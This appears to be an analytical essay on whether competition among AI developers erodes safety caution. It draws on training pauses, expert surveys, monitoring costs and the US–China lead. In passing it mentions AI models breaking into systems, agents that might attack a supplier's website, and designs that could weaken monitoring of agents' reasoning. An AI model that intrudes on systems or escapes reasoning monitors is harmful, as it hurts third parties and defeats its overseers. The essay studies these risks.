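*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, before GPT-6 Astra came out, experts worried about a method OpenAI used to make the model more efficient. They thought it could lead people to lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner. OpenAI was expanding that kind of monitoring in the same weeks. Efficiency matters a great deal in competition between AI companies. On one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские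 модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). But a company without rivals would also want its models to be cheaper to run, so the design is only weak evidence that competition reduced caution.

### Whether rivals slowed down

Other companies also paused or delayed work. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had already disclosed break-ins by its own models. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, a view that suited Meta's interests because it was trying to catch up.

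There is no sign that anyone waited for OpenAI. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index when it came out, five fewer than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra. By mid-November Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

However, the pauses did not ruin OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on several tests, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company can apparently interrupt its most advanced training for a few weeks, twice in one summer and autumn, and remain among the leaders. This is evidence against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible, but we can infer little from it about a six-month pause.

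### Why these cases cannot show cause

The companies' conduct fits several explanations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its August measures were simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was also worried about other developers' progress while it was slowing down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

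Competition can make a company more careful as well as less. Few businesses will use an agent that might break into a supplier's website, so OpenAI could have scrapped GPT-6.1 mainly to protect its sales. It was also seeking investors, who would not welcome another scandal. If these commercial motives explain the decision, we should expect companies to be more careful about faults that customers notice than about dangers that fall mostly on other people.

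Large spending commitments can also put pressure on a developer to hurry, even without rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A monopolist with commitments on that scale would also want to release products quickly. But Anthropic might have committed much less without rivals, so competition could still be part of the cause.

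Comparing companies' behaviour before and after competition intensified isn't enough to show whether competition made them less careful, because models were becoming more dangerous over the same period. Suppose a developer tested its models for two weeks in 2025 and four weeks in 2026, but would have tested them for twelve weeks in 2026 without rivals. An observer would see testing time double, but couldn't see that competition had shortened it by eight weeks.

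Timing can be misleading too. Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei to demand fewer limits on military use. The policy refers to competitors, but someone who knew only the dates might blame the Pentagon for the broken promise. The public record is also uneven, because companies have good reason to announce a pause, while skipped tests usually become public only through leaks.

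Employees can say more about motives. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa describe the logic behind his complaint, in which a company may see the danger of going too fast and still decide it can't slow down because a competitor won't. Some researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his concern. These accounts make the racing explanation more believable, but employees can't know what their companies would have done without competitors.

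### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

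The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments added no further protections, and between 5% and 10% with practical protections.

A catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the 16.6% is not comparable with the 75% in Gan's main scenario. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as expert beliefs rather than measured frequencies. More importantly for the racing claim, their definition already assumes that competition makes unsafe releases more likely. The survey measures how much harm experts expect from racing, but not whether OpenAI would have tested a model for longer without Anthropic.

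The estimated chance of catastrophe from centralised power stayed above 10% even with protections. The experts seem to have thought practical measures would do more to bring the danger of competition below that level, which counts against proposals to end the race by merging the competitors.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 large listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. The sample left out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed. Companies also have an obvious reason not to tell investors that competition makes them careless, so their silence is poor evidence that it doesn't.

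### How leaders have used their time

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it wanted to avoid speeding up the industry. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay gave Anthropic some months of research, but the industry sped up anyway.

GPT-4 gave OpenAI the longest lead in Epoch AI's data. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, the company spent about six months making it safer. So its longest period of testing came when it was furthest ahead, as Amodei would predict. But this is only one case, and later models may also have got less time because testing had been automated.

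OpenAI's use of the rest of that lead is less encouraging. In July 2023 it promised a new team working on how to control superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over the next four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

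Anthropic did better when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave its partners time to fix software flaws. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, about two months later. Anthropic gave up sales for safety, but it delayed only the release of a finished model and kept working on its successors.

Stopping development is harder for a company whose lead lasts only weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, about half the median seven weeks that a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because the next top model may also be its own.

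The American lead over China is longer than the leads American companies have over one another, but no single company can use it to be more cautious while its domestic rivals are so close. The government could make all the American companies slow down together. Its restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 came closest to doing this, but they applied to users rather than to training.

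Since 2023, no American law has required developers to use any of this lead for safety. Amodei could reply that a lead of about seven months is too short, and that politicians would feel freer to act with a lead of two years. They might, but the government's actions so far give little reason to expect it.

### What caution would cost

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, bases its 1–2% estimate for the cost of safety rules on what testing costs now. Alexander puts METR's annual budget at about $5 million and that of Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests models, at about $15 million. He allows $25 million for an AI company to do similar work itself. That $25 million is 0.1% or less of a training cost of at least $25 billion for GPT-6.

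People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and devices that reveal where chips are.

Alexander equates America's tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Raising the cost of training by 2% would cut this advantage to about 9.8-fold. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, the share of the lead lost is

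log(10 / 9.8) / log(10) ≈ 0.9%

or between three and six days. The same formula can be applied to other assumptions and policies:

| | Compute advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's estimate for safety rules | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| His first 1%, recalculated for a $5 billion training run | 9.5-fold | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Monitoring that adds 20% to all computing costs | 8.3-fold | 1 to 2 months |
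| Large sales of advanced chips to China | 2-fold | 8 to 17 months |

The second row shows how much testing's share of the cost depends on his assumption about training costs. If a run costs $5 billion, $25 million of testing is 0.5% of that, and spending ten times as much on testing raises the share to 5%.

The third row is based on OpenAI's experience. Since the July attack, its monitoring system has checked a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment the model processes, and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing. If the staff on call cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that all this adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. It does not monitor everything, so a loss of one to two months is an upper limit. If a quarter of its computing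 needed monitoring, the loss would be one to two weeks.

Alexander was estimating the burden of laws on disclosure and testing, so OpenAI's figure does not refute his estimate. But it does suggest that the safeguards needed for dangerous agents are considerably more burdensome than those laws. His estimate also leaves out pauses. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, four to eight times the three to six days of delay he estimated for the laws.

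The last row uses a forecast that Alexander cites, in which chip sales cut the American advantage to about twofold. Even if his figure for safety rules is ten times too low, the sales would still shrink the lead several times more than the rules would. A politician who opposes safety testing because of China but supports selling China advanced chips therefore has the priorities backwards.

He also argues that safety rules could lengthen the American lead, because making developers secure their data centres would hinder Chinese spies, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. OpenAI's experience also suggests that caution can save time. Before July, the company did not monitor every training run in which its models used tools. Better monitoring that spring would have taken some computing power but might have spared the company weeks of lost training in August.
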